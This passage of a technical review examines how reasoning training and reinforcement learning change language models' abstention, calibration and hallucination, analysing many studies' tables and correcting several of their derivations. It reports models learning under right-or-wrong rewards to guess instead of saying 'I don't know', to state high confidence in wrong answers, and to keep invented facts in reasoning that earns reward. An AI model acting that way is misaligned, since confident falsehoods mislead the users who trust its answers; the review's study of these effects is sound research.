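Abstention fell to zero in both models. In Llama's training run, this happened early, and accuracy kept rising afterwards. The BioASQ result shows that the habit of answering carried over to a different set of factual questions. Without this kind of generalisation, the incentive argument would not explain why models guess on questions they almost never get right.

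Qwen's share of wrong answers on NQ rose by 18.5 percentage points, while Llama's fell by 11.6. Llama had abstained on few questions to begin with, and its accuracy rose by much more than its abstention rate fell. So a model can stop saying "I don't know" and still give fewer false answers, although it then no longer declines questions it can't answer.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on the reference answers, without reinforcement learning, and abstention again fell to zero. Qwen then gave wrong answers to 69.9% of NQ questions, more than after reinforcement learning. In both kinds of training, every question had a reference answer and "I don't know" was never the desired response.

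Learning particular falsehoods during training can also affect whether a model abstains. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) used multiple-choice questions that included the option "None of the above". Models chose that option less often after reinforcement learning had reinforced one of their own hallucinations, and they retained these hallucinations in later checkpoints. Choosing "None of the above" is a claim that the other options are wrong, so it is not quite equivalent to saying "I don't know".

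### Reinforcement learning and imitation

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the most widely cited figure on reasoning training and abstention. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These may lack necessary details, contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. The benchmark defines abstention broadly, so a model can abstain by pointing out a false premise as well as by saying "I don't know". A language model grades the responses, and its grades matched human labels on 88% of a test sample.

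Kirichenko and colleagues report that "reasoning fine-tuning" reduces abstention by 24% on average, based on two pairs of models. Average abstention recall was 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, against 0.66 for the model it is based on, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. It was 0.43 for s1.1, against 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The drops are 20 and 28 percentage points, which average to 24.

Developers trained both reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning examples, without reinforcement learning for reasoning. The first model learned to imitate examples from DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. The comparison shows that a large loss of abstention can accompany imitation alone. Reinforcement learning might still be an indirect cause, if R1 had learned to always answer and its examples transferred that tendency, but the comparison can't establish that. *The Missing "I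 Don't Know"* (2026) cites the 24% figure to argue that outcome-based reinforcement learning selects against declining to answer, but the figure is weak support for the same reason.

The test procedure may have added to the drop. The team gave the two reasoning models up to 4,000 tokens to reason and then inserted "Final Answer" before the answer. This cue could encourage a specific answer, and the instruction-tuned models did not receive it.

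The same benchmark includes a better test of reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint of its Tülu 3 models after each stage of training. The developers started from Llama 3.1 base models and applied supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. The table gives average recall on unanswerable questions and average accuracy on answerable ones.

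| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

RLVR lowered abstention recall by two points in the smaller model and one point in the 70B model, which Kirichenko and colleagues describe as a degradation. The direction matches the incentive argument, but the drops are small given that the automatic grader is imperfect, and the final checkpoints still abstain more than the base models.

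This effect is much weaker than the near-total loss in the Hallucination Tax experiment, and differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Shi and colleagues invited "I don't know" in every prompt and counted only that phrase, while the AbstentionBench grader also accepts caveats and corrected premises. RLVR might remove a short, explicit refusal without affecting those other responses. The amount of training and the models' earlier preference training may also matter.

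*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks Mistral and Llama models, including the 8B Tülu model, through a similar sequence of training stages, using 22,267 questions. It reports that DPO and RLVR increased one category of confident errors by up to 13.7 times. This figure covers both methods, so it does not isolate the effect of RLVR, and it counts confident errors rather than abstentions.

### Reinforcement learning alone and full pipelines

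In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the effect depends on the whole sequence of training. They sorted released reasoning models into three groups: those trained with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples followed by reinforcement learning, those trained with reinforcement learning alone, and those trained with fine-tuning alone. They then compared each model with a non-reasoning counterpart on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA.

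All four models trained with the full pipeline were more accurate than their counterparts on both tests. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. All three models trained by reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy on TriviaQA. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell by 29.9 points, DeepMath-Zero by 20.1 and DAPO-Qwen-32B by 5.6. Two of them also lost accuracy on SimpleQA. The five models trained by fine-tuning alone lost between 0.4 and 9.6 points on the average of the two tests.

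These results do not show that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning prevents the harm. The team compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3 because it could not easily run the base model from which R1 was trained. It compared Qwen3-32B with the same model with its reasoning mode switched off, which measures the effect of reasoning before an answer, not the effect of training. It did compare GLM-4-Z1-32B with its base model, but the difference combines the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. GLM-4-Z1-32B gained only 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA.

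The comparisons for reinforcement learning alone are cleaner because their baselines are the models from which training began. However, Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, which can fall without any rise in false answers. For example, some responses never reached an answer, which is a failure but not a hallucination in the narrow sense. In 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's failures on SimpleQA, the chain of thought kept repeating the same flawed idea, sometimes until it ran out of space. The figure for GLM-4-Z1-32B was 5.6%.

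Some of the losses in factual accuracy may be due to the subject of the training. DeepMath-Zero was trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning alone and became worse at trivia. Gao and colleagues also used only reinforcement learning, but they trained their models on factual questions, and the models became more accurate on such questions. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on reasoning therefore does not always reduce factual accuracy.

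Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they used released models and did not control the training data, the number of steps or the settings. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of full pipelines as still in dispute, and Li and Ng's comparisons of R1-style models suggest more hallucination. Settling the question would require counting correct answers, errors and abstentions separately in checkpoints from each stage of one full pipeline.

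### Other rewards and larger models

Reinforcement learning can also increase abstention if the reward changes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used GRPO with a reward for factual accuracy on two Qwen3 models, which began to abstain when uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate on short factual questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The models in the earlier experiments therefore abstained less because of the reward used, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

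Evidence on the largest models is less direct, because their developers rarely release checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. On AbstentionBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had an average recall of 0.66, close to the 0.69 of GPT-4o, which does not use long reasoning. The two models may differ in much of their training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either.

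Researchers can instead vary how long a finished model reasons. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks a model's statements against a simulated world, reports that GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning disabled and at the high reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 7.2% without reasoning and 8.1% at the maximum setting. These small differences suggest that longer reasoning is not in itself a major cause of hallucination on this test. They don't show the effect of training, because each model's parameters are the same at every setting.

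Whether reasoning models abstain also depends on how the question is asked. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about invented terms and entities, and reports that reasoning models are more likely than other models to abstain when asked whether such a thing exists. But they fail substantially more often when the question assumes it does, for example by asking for its date or place, and their overall hallucination rates are higher. A single refusal rate can therefore hide opposite changes on different kinds of question.

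### Whether the models still detect the problem

A model could stop abstaining because it no longer detects that a question is unanswerable, or because it detects this and answers anyway. Yao and colleagues looked for the first failure with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer will be correct. They report that the probe's accuracy fell from 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero, and conclude that reinforcement learning alone removes some of the model's internal information about uncertainty.

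Their figures do not support this conclusion. Nine of the ten reported probe accuracies are identical to the same models' accuracies on TriviaQA. A probe that always predicted "correct" would get the same accuracies without using any information from the activations.

Other evidence favours the second explanation. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it isn't. In AbstentionBench, the two distilled models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite final answer. This is weaker evidence than a reliable probe would give, because the written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. If the information survives training, a different reward could teach the model to act on it.

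## How the training algorithm inflates confidence

A model that answers every question can still be useful if its confidence shows which answers to doubt. The usual reward does not depend on confidence, but reinforcement learning changes confidence anyway, because every update makes some responses more probable and others less. A model can therefore become overconfident even if it never had the option to abstain.

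### Three kinds of confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three ways of measuring a model's confidence:

- Token probability is the probability that the model gave to the text it generated. Some researchers use the answer token alone, and others use the whole response.
- Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%" or "highly likely".
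- Agreement is the share of repeated samples that end in the same answer. It costs more to measure, since the model has to answer each question many times.

Agreement across rollouts, token probability and stated confidence can differ widely for one answer. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts say that 360 has 24 divisors and the other 12 say 18. Agreement on 24 is 25%. But in each of those four rollouts, the model first concludes "so there are 24 divisors", then writes 24 in the answer box with a probability close to 1. If someone then asks how sure it is, it may write "90%".

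### How reinforcement concentrates probability

Suppose instead that 60% of a model's rollouts end in 24, the correct answer, and 40% in 18. GRPO makes 24 more likely at each update, and with enough training 18 almost disappears. The model's certainty is justified on this question because 24 is correct. It does harm only if the model becomes equally certain on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

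If nothing in the objective preserves variety, an optimal solution can put all the probability on a single response. Ma and colleagues offer a proof that any optimal solution must do so, which is too strong as worded. If two derivations both reach 24, a model that splits its probability between them also earns the full reward, as they acknowledge in the appendix. The answer's probability still goes to 1, because both derivations end in the same answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that, in practice, training for expected reward can leave much of the probability on single outputs.

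Ma and colleagues extend the argument to new questions by pointing out that a small change in a question changes the model's probabilities only slightly but can change the right answer completely. For example, 360 has 24 divisors and 361 has three. A model trained to give its answer for 360 a very high probability may give a wrong answer for 361 nearly the same probability.

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training also makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It measured confidence by perplexity, which is low when a response's tokens were probable on average. During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math models, accuracy on held-out problems rose, but AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right from wrong responses to the same question, steadily fell.

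One proposed explanation is that GRPO raises the probability of correct responses relative to wrong ones, regardless of their current probabilities. It continues to do this on easy questions where the correct response is already far more probable. The whole distribution then sharpens, and wrong responses become more probable along with correct ones. The mathematics shows only that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve AUROC, so the evidence that AUROC gets worse is experimental.

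Their fix changes the advantage so that training reinforces a correct response more strongly if the model gives it a lower probability than the wrong responses in its group, and less strongly if its probability is already well above theirs. The method also leaves out correct responses to which the original model gave a very low probability, on the assumption that many are lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues report calibration gains of up to 15% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's.

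### Confidence before and after GRPO

Ma and colleagues tracked token confidence during a GRPO run on Qwen3-8B with long-reasoning mode switched off. The run used the same DeepScaleR problems as the Hallucination Tax experiment. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model's confidence ended up almost equally high across everything it wrote.

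ECE can fall during training simply because accuracy rises, so the team also reports positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

PCE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × (confidence − accuracy), over overconfident bins only

Suppose half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, and the other half have 50% confidence and 70% accuracy. ECE is 0.25, the average of the 30-point and 20-point gaps. PCE is 0.15 because it counts the second gap as zero, since the model was underconfident there.

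The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The team measured stated confidence in separate runs, with a prompt that asked for a number.

| Measure | Token probability, before → after GRPO | Stated confidence, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

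The paper's main evidence for growing overconfidence is the rise in token PCE from 0.312 to 0.362. But ECE improved for both token and stated confidence, and PCE improved for stated confidence. Mean token confidence rose by about 10 points and accuracy by about 11, so the average gap between them did not widen. The PCE figures are also hard to interpret because PCE omits some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger when both use the same bins. Yet after GRPO, the table lists a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248.

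The fall in AUROC is clearer evidence of harm. After GRPO, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

Token confidence has a further problem. The paper defines it as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but the responses averaged more than 1,000 tokens, so a product of 0.88 would require a typical token probability of about 0.9999. The published figure is therefore probably an average per token. That average measures how predictable the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be right. Wang and colleagues avoid calculating ECE from perplexity for this reason.

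### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that adding a calibration term to the reward, to correct overconfidence, creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If a model is overconfident and its correct responses tend to be its more confident ones, reinforcing correct responses also raises its average confidence. An update that lowered its confidence would tend to make correct responses less likely.

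However, the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target, so it ignores the part of the gap between confidence and accuracy that closes as accuracy rises. Moving 10% of the probability from a wrong response to a correct one raises accuracy by 10 points. It raises average confidence by less, unless the model had zero confidence in the wrong response and complete confidence in the correct one. If the calibration loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, reinforcing correct responses improves both accuracy and calibration, so the two no longer conflict.

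Experiments give better support for separating the two goals. In the team's method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a number for its confidence. The answer receives the usual reward of 1 or 0, while the confidence receives a penalty equal to its distance from a target. This target is the average of the group's accuracy and the rollout's own correctness (1 or 0). If two of eight rollouts are correct, the target is 0.625 for each correct one and 0.125 for each wrong one. DCPO calculates a separate advantage for each part and applies it only to that part's tokens.

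Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy, about the same as with GRPO, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.128. When the team used the same rewards without separating them, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. DCPO also matched or nearly matched GRPO's accuracy, with lower ECE, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B.

The penalty is flawed because it grows in proportion to the distance from the target. In the group with two correct rollouts, a model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would minimize its expected penalty by stating 12.5%, although its true chance of being right was 25%. DCPO also corrects only stated confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens still receive the right-or-wrong reward, so their probabilities can keep concentrating.

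### Why the answer token is nearly always certain

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied only the probability of the answer token. Their tasks had fixed options, such as the letters A to E or "Safe" and "Unsafe", so a single token could express each decision. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and separately on 500 from a content moderation dataset.

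The table gives results on CommonsenseQA. The last row is the team's repair.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.074 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| GRPO with calibration loss | 73.7% | 0.160 | 82.4% | 0.106 |

GRPO lowered ECE slightly, but mainly by raising accuracy. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, the smaller model's average confidence was about 97% before GRPO and 98% after. The overconfidence here was therefore present before GRPO, which did not correct it.

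To find out why, the team sampled 64 responses per question from the models before training. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the model gave the answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was correct. Reinforcement learning can only make sampled responses more or less likely, and almost none of these samples had moderate confidence. Even if more had, a right-or-wrong reward would not have favored them for being well calibrated, because it does not measure confidence.

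A second experiment tested where this certainty comes from. The team replaced a model's reasoning with text that the model had written for another question and that led to a different option from the one it had reached. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. The answer token therefore copies the conclusion of the preceding reasoning. Its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, but is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound.

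Any remaining uncertainty has to appear earlier, in which line of reasoning the model follows. If different samples reach different conclusions, their disagreement can reveal uncertainty that no single answer token shows. Yaldiz and colleagues did not measure agreement between samples.

Two differences could explain why supervised fine-tuning produced much better calibration. Its loss has the same form as the pretraining loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. The fine-tuned models also answered directly, without any reasoning to copy from, so the answer token's probability had to reflect whatever uncertainty the model had. Because the comparison changes both the loss and the use of reasoning, it can't show how much each contributed.

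The fix removes the answer token from the GRPO update and trains it with a separate loss. If the answer is correct, the loss pushes its probability towards 1. If it is wrong, the loss pushes the probabilities towards an even split between the options, which represents complete uncertainty. This lowered ECE by 3 to 8 points in all twelve combinations of model and test set, while accuracy rose or fell by less than 3 points.

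Adjusting the confidence scores after training sometimes worked better than changing the training. Isotonic regression uses labelled examples to replace each confidence score with the accuracy of answers that had similar scores. Applied to the ordinary GRPO models, it reduced ECE on the moderation set to between 0.04 and 0.05, while changing the training alone reduced it to between 0.07 and 0.09. On a moderation test that neither method had used for fitting, the better method varied with the model. Developers with labelled data from the intended task may therefore not need to change the reinforcement learning, at least for choices between fixed options.

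All the models in this experiment were overconfident before training. Yaldiz and colleagues argue, but did not test, that RLVR would make a well-calibrated model overconfident too. If the model gave a correct answer token a probability of 0.7, training would raise that probability whenever the rollout earned a positive advantage.

The problem of missing rollouts also applies to stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that even a model rewarded for accurate confidence can learn only from the values it states during training. If it always writes "95%", it never produces a more accurate value for the reward to reinforce.

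### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's advantage formula can create overconfidence by itself, even when the reward favours accurate probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed this with forecasts of random events. An event happens with probability p, the model forecasts q, and the reward is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. The expected reward is highest when q equals p, which makes this a proper scoring rule.

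The true advantage of a forecast q is

A(q) = p × (ln q − μ₁) + (1 − p) × (ln(1 − q) − μ₀)

where μ₁ is the average reward of the model's forecasts when the event happens, and μ₀ is their average reward when it doesn't. If GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, its expected advantage is (G − 1)/G times A(q), where G is the number of rollouts. This has the right sign and is only slightly too small. With the division, the expected advantage is approximately

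(p/σ₁) × (ln q − μ₁) + ((1 − p)/σ₀) × (ln(1 − q) − μ₀)

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations of a group's rewards under the two outcomes. When most forecasts are above 0.5, rewards vary more if the event fails to happen, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁. The division then reduces the weight of exactly those cases that punish overconfidence.

For example, suppose p is 0.7, and half the forecasts in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.8, all scored on the same outcome. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.22, so the higher forecast scores 0.07 above the group mean. If it does not, the rewards are −1.20 and −1.61, and the higher forecast scores 0.20 below the mean. Without the division, the higher forecast's expected advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.20, or about −0.01, so training correctly discourages it.

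The division turns these two differences into +1 and −1. The expected advantage of forecasting 0.8 becomes 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4, so training reinforces that forecast over the true probability of 0.7. A forecast of 0.9 would then beat 0.8 in the same way, and forecasts would keep moving towards certainty.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on synthetic data, using 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers. The model was only a table of adjustable probabilities over forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99. When trained with ordinary GRPO, it settled on a forecast of 0.01 for every category with a rate below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5.

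They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from CRISPR experiments, in which biologists reduce the activity of one gene in a cell and measure the effect on others. The model predicted whether a given change would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. They compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, and with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

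| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. The CRISPR comparison may slightly exaggerate the problem, because the GRPO model's validation reward began to fall early in training and the researchers kept a late checkpoint to see where its forecasts would settle.

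This result does not transfer directly to factual questions or mathematics, which have fixed answers. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the division multiplies every advantage in a group by the same positive number, so no advantage changes sign. Removing the division also does not eliminate the overconfidence that this reward produces. Wang and colleagues trained without it, and their models' AUROC still fell.

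The bias matters more when the reward scores the model's stated probability. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar distortion in the calculated advantages when they used the Brier score as the reward, but they did not train a model with that reward.

### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

Other experiments suggest that reasoning makes models better at expressing doubt. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. Each model chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. (Two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical results throughout the main tables, probably because of a copying error, so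 the true count may differ.)

The gain in calibration did not require higher accuracy. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart GLM-4, but it had a lower expected calibration error (0.209 against 0.246), and its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.721 against 0.643).

The improvement seems to come from the content of the reasoning. Yoon and colleagues took the chains of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA and removed the passages in which it explored alternatives or reversed a step. ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no chain of thought, although accuracy did not fall. Removing only the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. When the team put three examples of this exploratory reasoning in GLM-4's prompt, without further training, its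 ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports a stronger correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being correct in reasoning models. But forcing models to continue reasoning after they had finished did not reliably help in Yoon and colleagues' tests, and Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. However, their models were judging how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, rather than judging their own answers.

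These results are compatible with the studies of GRPO because they measure stated confidence rather than the probability of the answer token. The answer token repeats a conclusion already reached, whereas a stated percentage can draw on the whole chain of thought, including alternatives the model considered. One response can therefore have a token probability near 1 and a stated confidence of 65%. The comparisons also differ, because Yoon and colleagues compared finished models, some of which had learned to reason by imitation alone. Their results do not show what reinforcement learning contributed.

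Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating that contribution in *Thinking Out Loud*. They tested stated confidence in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and in models that other developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to those distilled models. The last two rows count unattempted questions in SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual benchmark.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | Distilled, then reinforcement learning |
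|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy, 14B | 11.3% | 46.7% | 57.7% |
| AIME ECE, 14B | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 |
| AIME accuracy, 32B | 9.7% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| AIME ECE, 32B | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| SimpleQA ECE, 14B | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| SimpleQA ECE, 32B | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| Not attempted, 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Not attempted, 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Reinforcement learning improved ECE on AIME at both model sizes. Higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement in the 32B model, because its accuracy fell. The AIME set has only 60 different problems, but the models also improved on tests of science and general reasoning. Outcome-based training therefore does not always make stated confidence worse. It also lowered ECE in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but AUROC fell, unlike in the AIME results here. This may be because Ma and colleagues had switched off long reasoning.

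On factual questions, abstention fell mostly with distillation, and reinforcement learning changed it little. The models did not make up for abstaining less by stating low confidence in their answers. The 14B model trained with reinforcement learning answered about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and its ECE of 0.705 implies an average stated confidence of roughly 75%. Exploring alternatives can help a model find a weak step in a mathematical argument, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model has remembered an obscure fact correctly.

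## False statements inside the chain of thought

When a model bases its stated confidence on its whole chain of thought, that confidence is only as reliable as the statements in the chain. An outcome-based reward is based only on the final answer, so a model can receive full reward for reasoning that contains invented facts.

### One advantage for every sentence

The actor Heath Ledger was born in Perth, so the correct answer to "What is the capital of the country where the actor Heath Ledger was born?" is Canberra. In one rollout, the model writes that he was born in Melbourne, that Melbourne is in Australia and that Australia's capital is Canberra. In another, it writes that he was born in Perth, that Perth is in Australia and that Australia's capital is Sydney. If these two rollouts form a group, GRPO gives every token of the first an advantage of +1 and every token of the second an advantage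 of −1. The update makes the model more likely to write the false birthplace and less likely to write the true one.

Credit assignment is the task of working out which steps earned a reward. GRPO does this only by averaging over rollouts. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts give the false birthplace, Melbourne, and the other 8 say Perth, and six rollouts in each group end in the rewarded answer, Canberra. The advantages of the Melbourne rollouts add up to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages the false birthplace. If only four of the Melbourne rollouts end in Canberra, their advantages add up to about −2.1, and training discourages it.

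With enough rollouts, an outcome-based reward discourages false steps that make a wrong answer more likely. It doesn't correct false steps that don't affect the answer, and it can reinforce those that help the model answer correctly, such as an invented justification that stops the model from abandoning a correct guess. With few rollouts, which false steps become more likely also depends on chance.

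### Li and Ng's comparison of twelve models

Li and Ng (2025) argue in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that this kind of reward makes reasoning models hallucinate more. (NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, published the paper as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*.) They compared six reasoning models with six non-reasoning counterparts on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. A language model judged whether each answer on these two benchmarks was truthful. HaluEval has 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers, and the tested model has to pick the correct one.

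The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct responses for three of the six pairs. The last row shows two OpenAI models that Li and Ng also tested but left out of the six pairs.

| Without → with reasoning training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
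| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

These comparisons are weak evidence about reinforcement learning. Four of the six reasoning models are distilled and never went through reinforcement learning themselves. The other two, R1 and QwQ-32B, went through it, but R1's training also included fine-tuning and preference rewards. The OpenAI pair shows the opposite result, with o1 doing better than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. R1 was also more accurate than V3 on SimpleQA in Yao and colleagues' comparison, so the result for R1 and V3 depends on the benchmark.

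The HaluEval scores are also too low for ignorance alone to explain. A model that picked one of the two answers at random would score about 50%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% and QwQ-32B 29.6%. Either these models strongly preferred the false answer, or many of their responses contained no usable choice, for example because they were incomplete or in the wrong format. The second explanation seems more likely for the distilled models, and unusable responses are not hallucinations in the narrow sense.

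Li and Ng randomly selected 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and classified the causes of R1's errors by hand. The most common cause was a mistake in the intermediate reasoning. The next most common was a mismatch between correct reasoning and an incorrect final answer. In other cases, R1 could have answered correctly partway through its reasoning, but it continued and ended up with the wrong answer. The remaining errors included incomplete output.

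Li and Ng suggest that outcome-based rewards cause the faulty reasoning because these rewards ignore the intermediate steps. Their classification is consistent with this but does not test it, because they did not classify V3's errors in the same way, so mistakes in reasoning may be equally common without reinforcement learning.

### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng also give three theorems about the right-or-wrong reward. They analyse REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates the model to make each rollout more likely, in proportion to the rollout's reward. A rollout with a reward of 0 therefore doesn't change the model.

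The first theorem concerns the variance of these updates. If p is the probability of a correct answer, and every correct rollout pushes the parameters by the same vector v, the variance is

p(1 − p) × ‖v‖²

The variance of the update, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p does, so Li and Ng are wrong to say that it is extremely high when p is small. Their proof correctly shows that the variance relative to the squared average update, (1 − p)/p, grows as p shrinks. That ratio is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.01, where 99 updates in 100 are zero and the other is a hundred times the average. Noisy updates make learning slow and unstable on hard questions, but the noise has no preferred direction, so it doesn't explain why a model would learn to state falsehoods.

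According to the second theorem, training must keep the model's entropy high, meaning that the model must spread its probability widely over different responses. The argument is that a model has to keep trying varied responses to find correct ones, and that some of what it tries will be hallucinations. But the proof derives high entropy from the assumption that every unexplored response keeps at least a minimum probability. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't impose that minimum. A model that always gives the same correct response earns the maximum reward with zero entropy, and in practice GRPO tends to concentrate probability, as it did in the experiments on confidence.

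The third theorem is that a model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no update, because it never earns a reward. This is true, and a real model can get close to that state on questions it almost never answers correctly. Li and Ng call this state a "spurious local optimum", but "plateau" is a better term because the state has the lowest possible reward.

A model that always says "I don't know" also never earns a reward, so by the same argument training leaves it unchanged. The theorem explains why a confident error can persist, but not why training would produce confident errors instead of abstentions. The incentive to guess explains that without any of the three theorems.

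### Rewards for individual sentences

Li and Ng's repair, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), scores the reasoning as well as the answer. It divides the chain of thought into sentences, and a separate model, the verifier, compares each one with passages of evidence about the question. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither. The total reward is

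answer reward (1 or 0) + average sentence score

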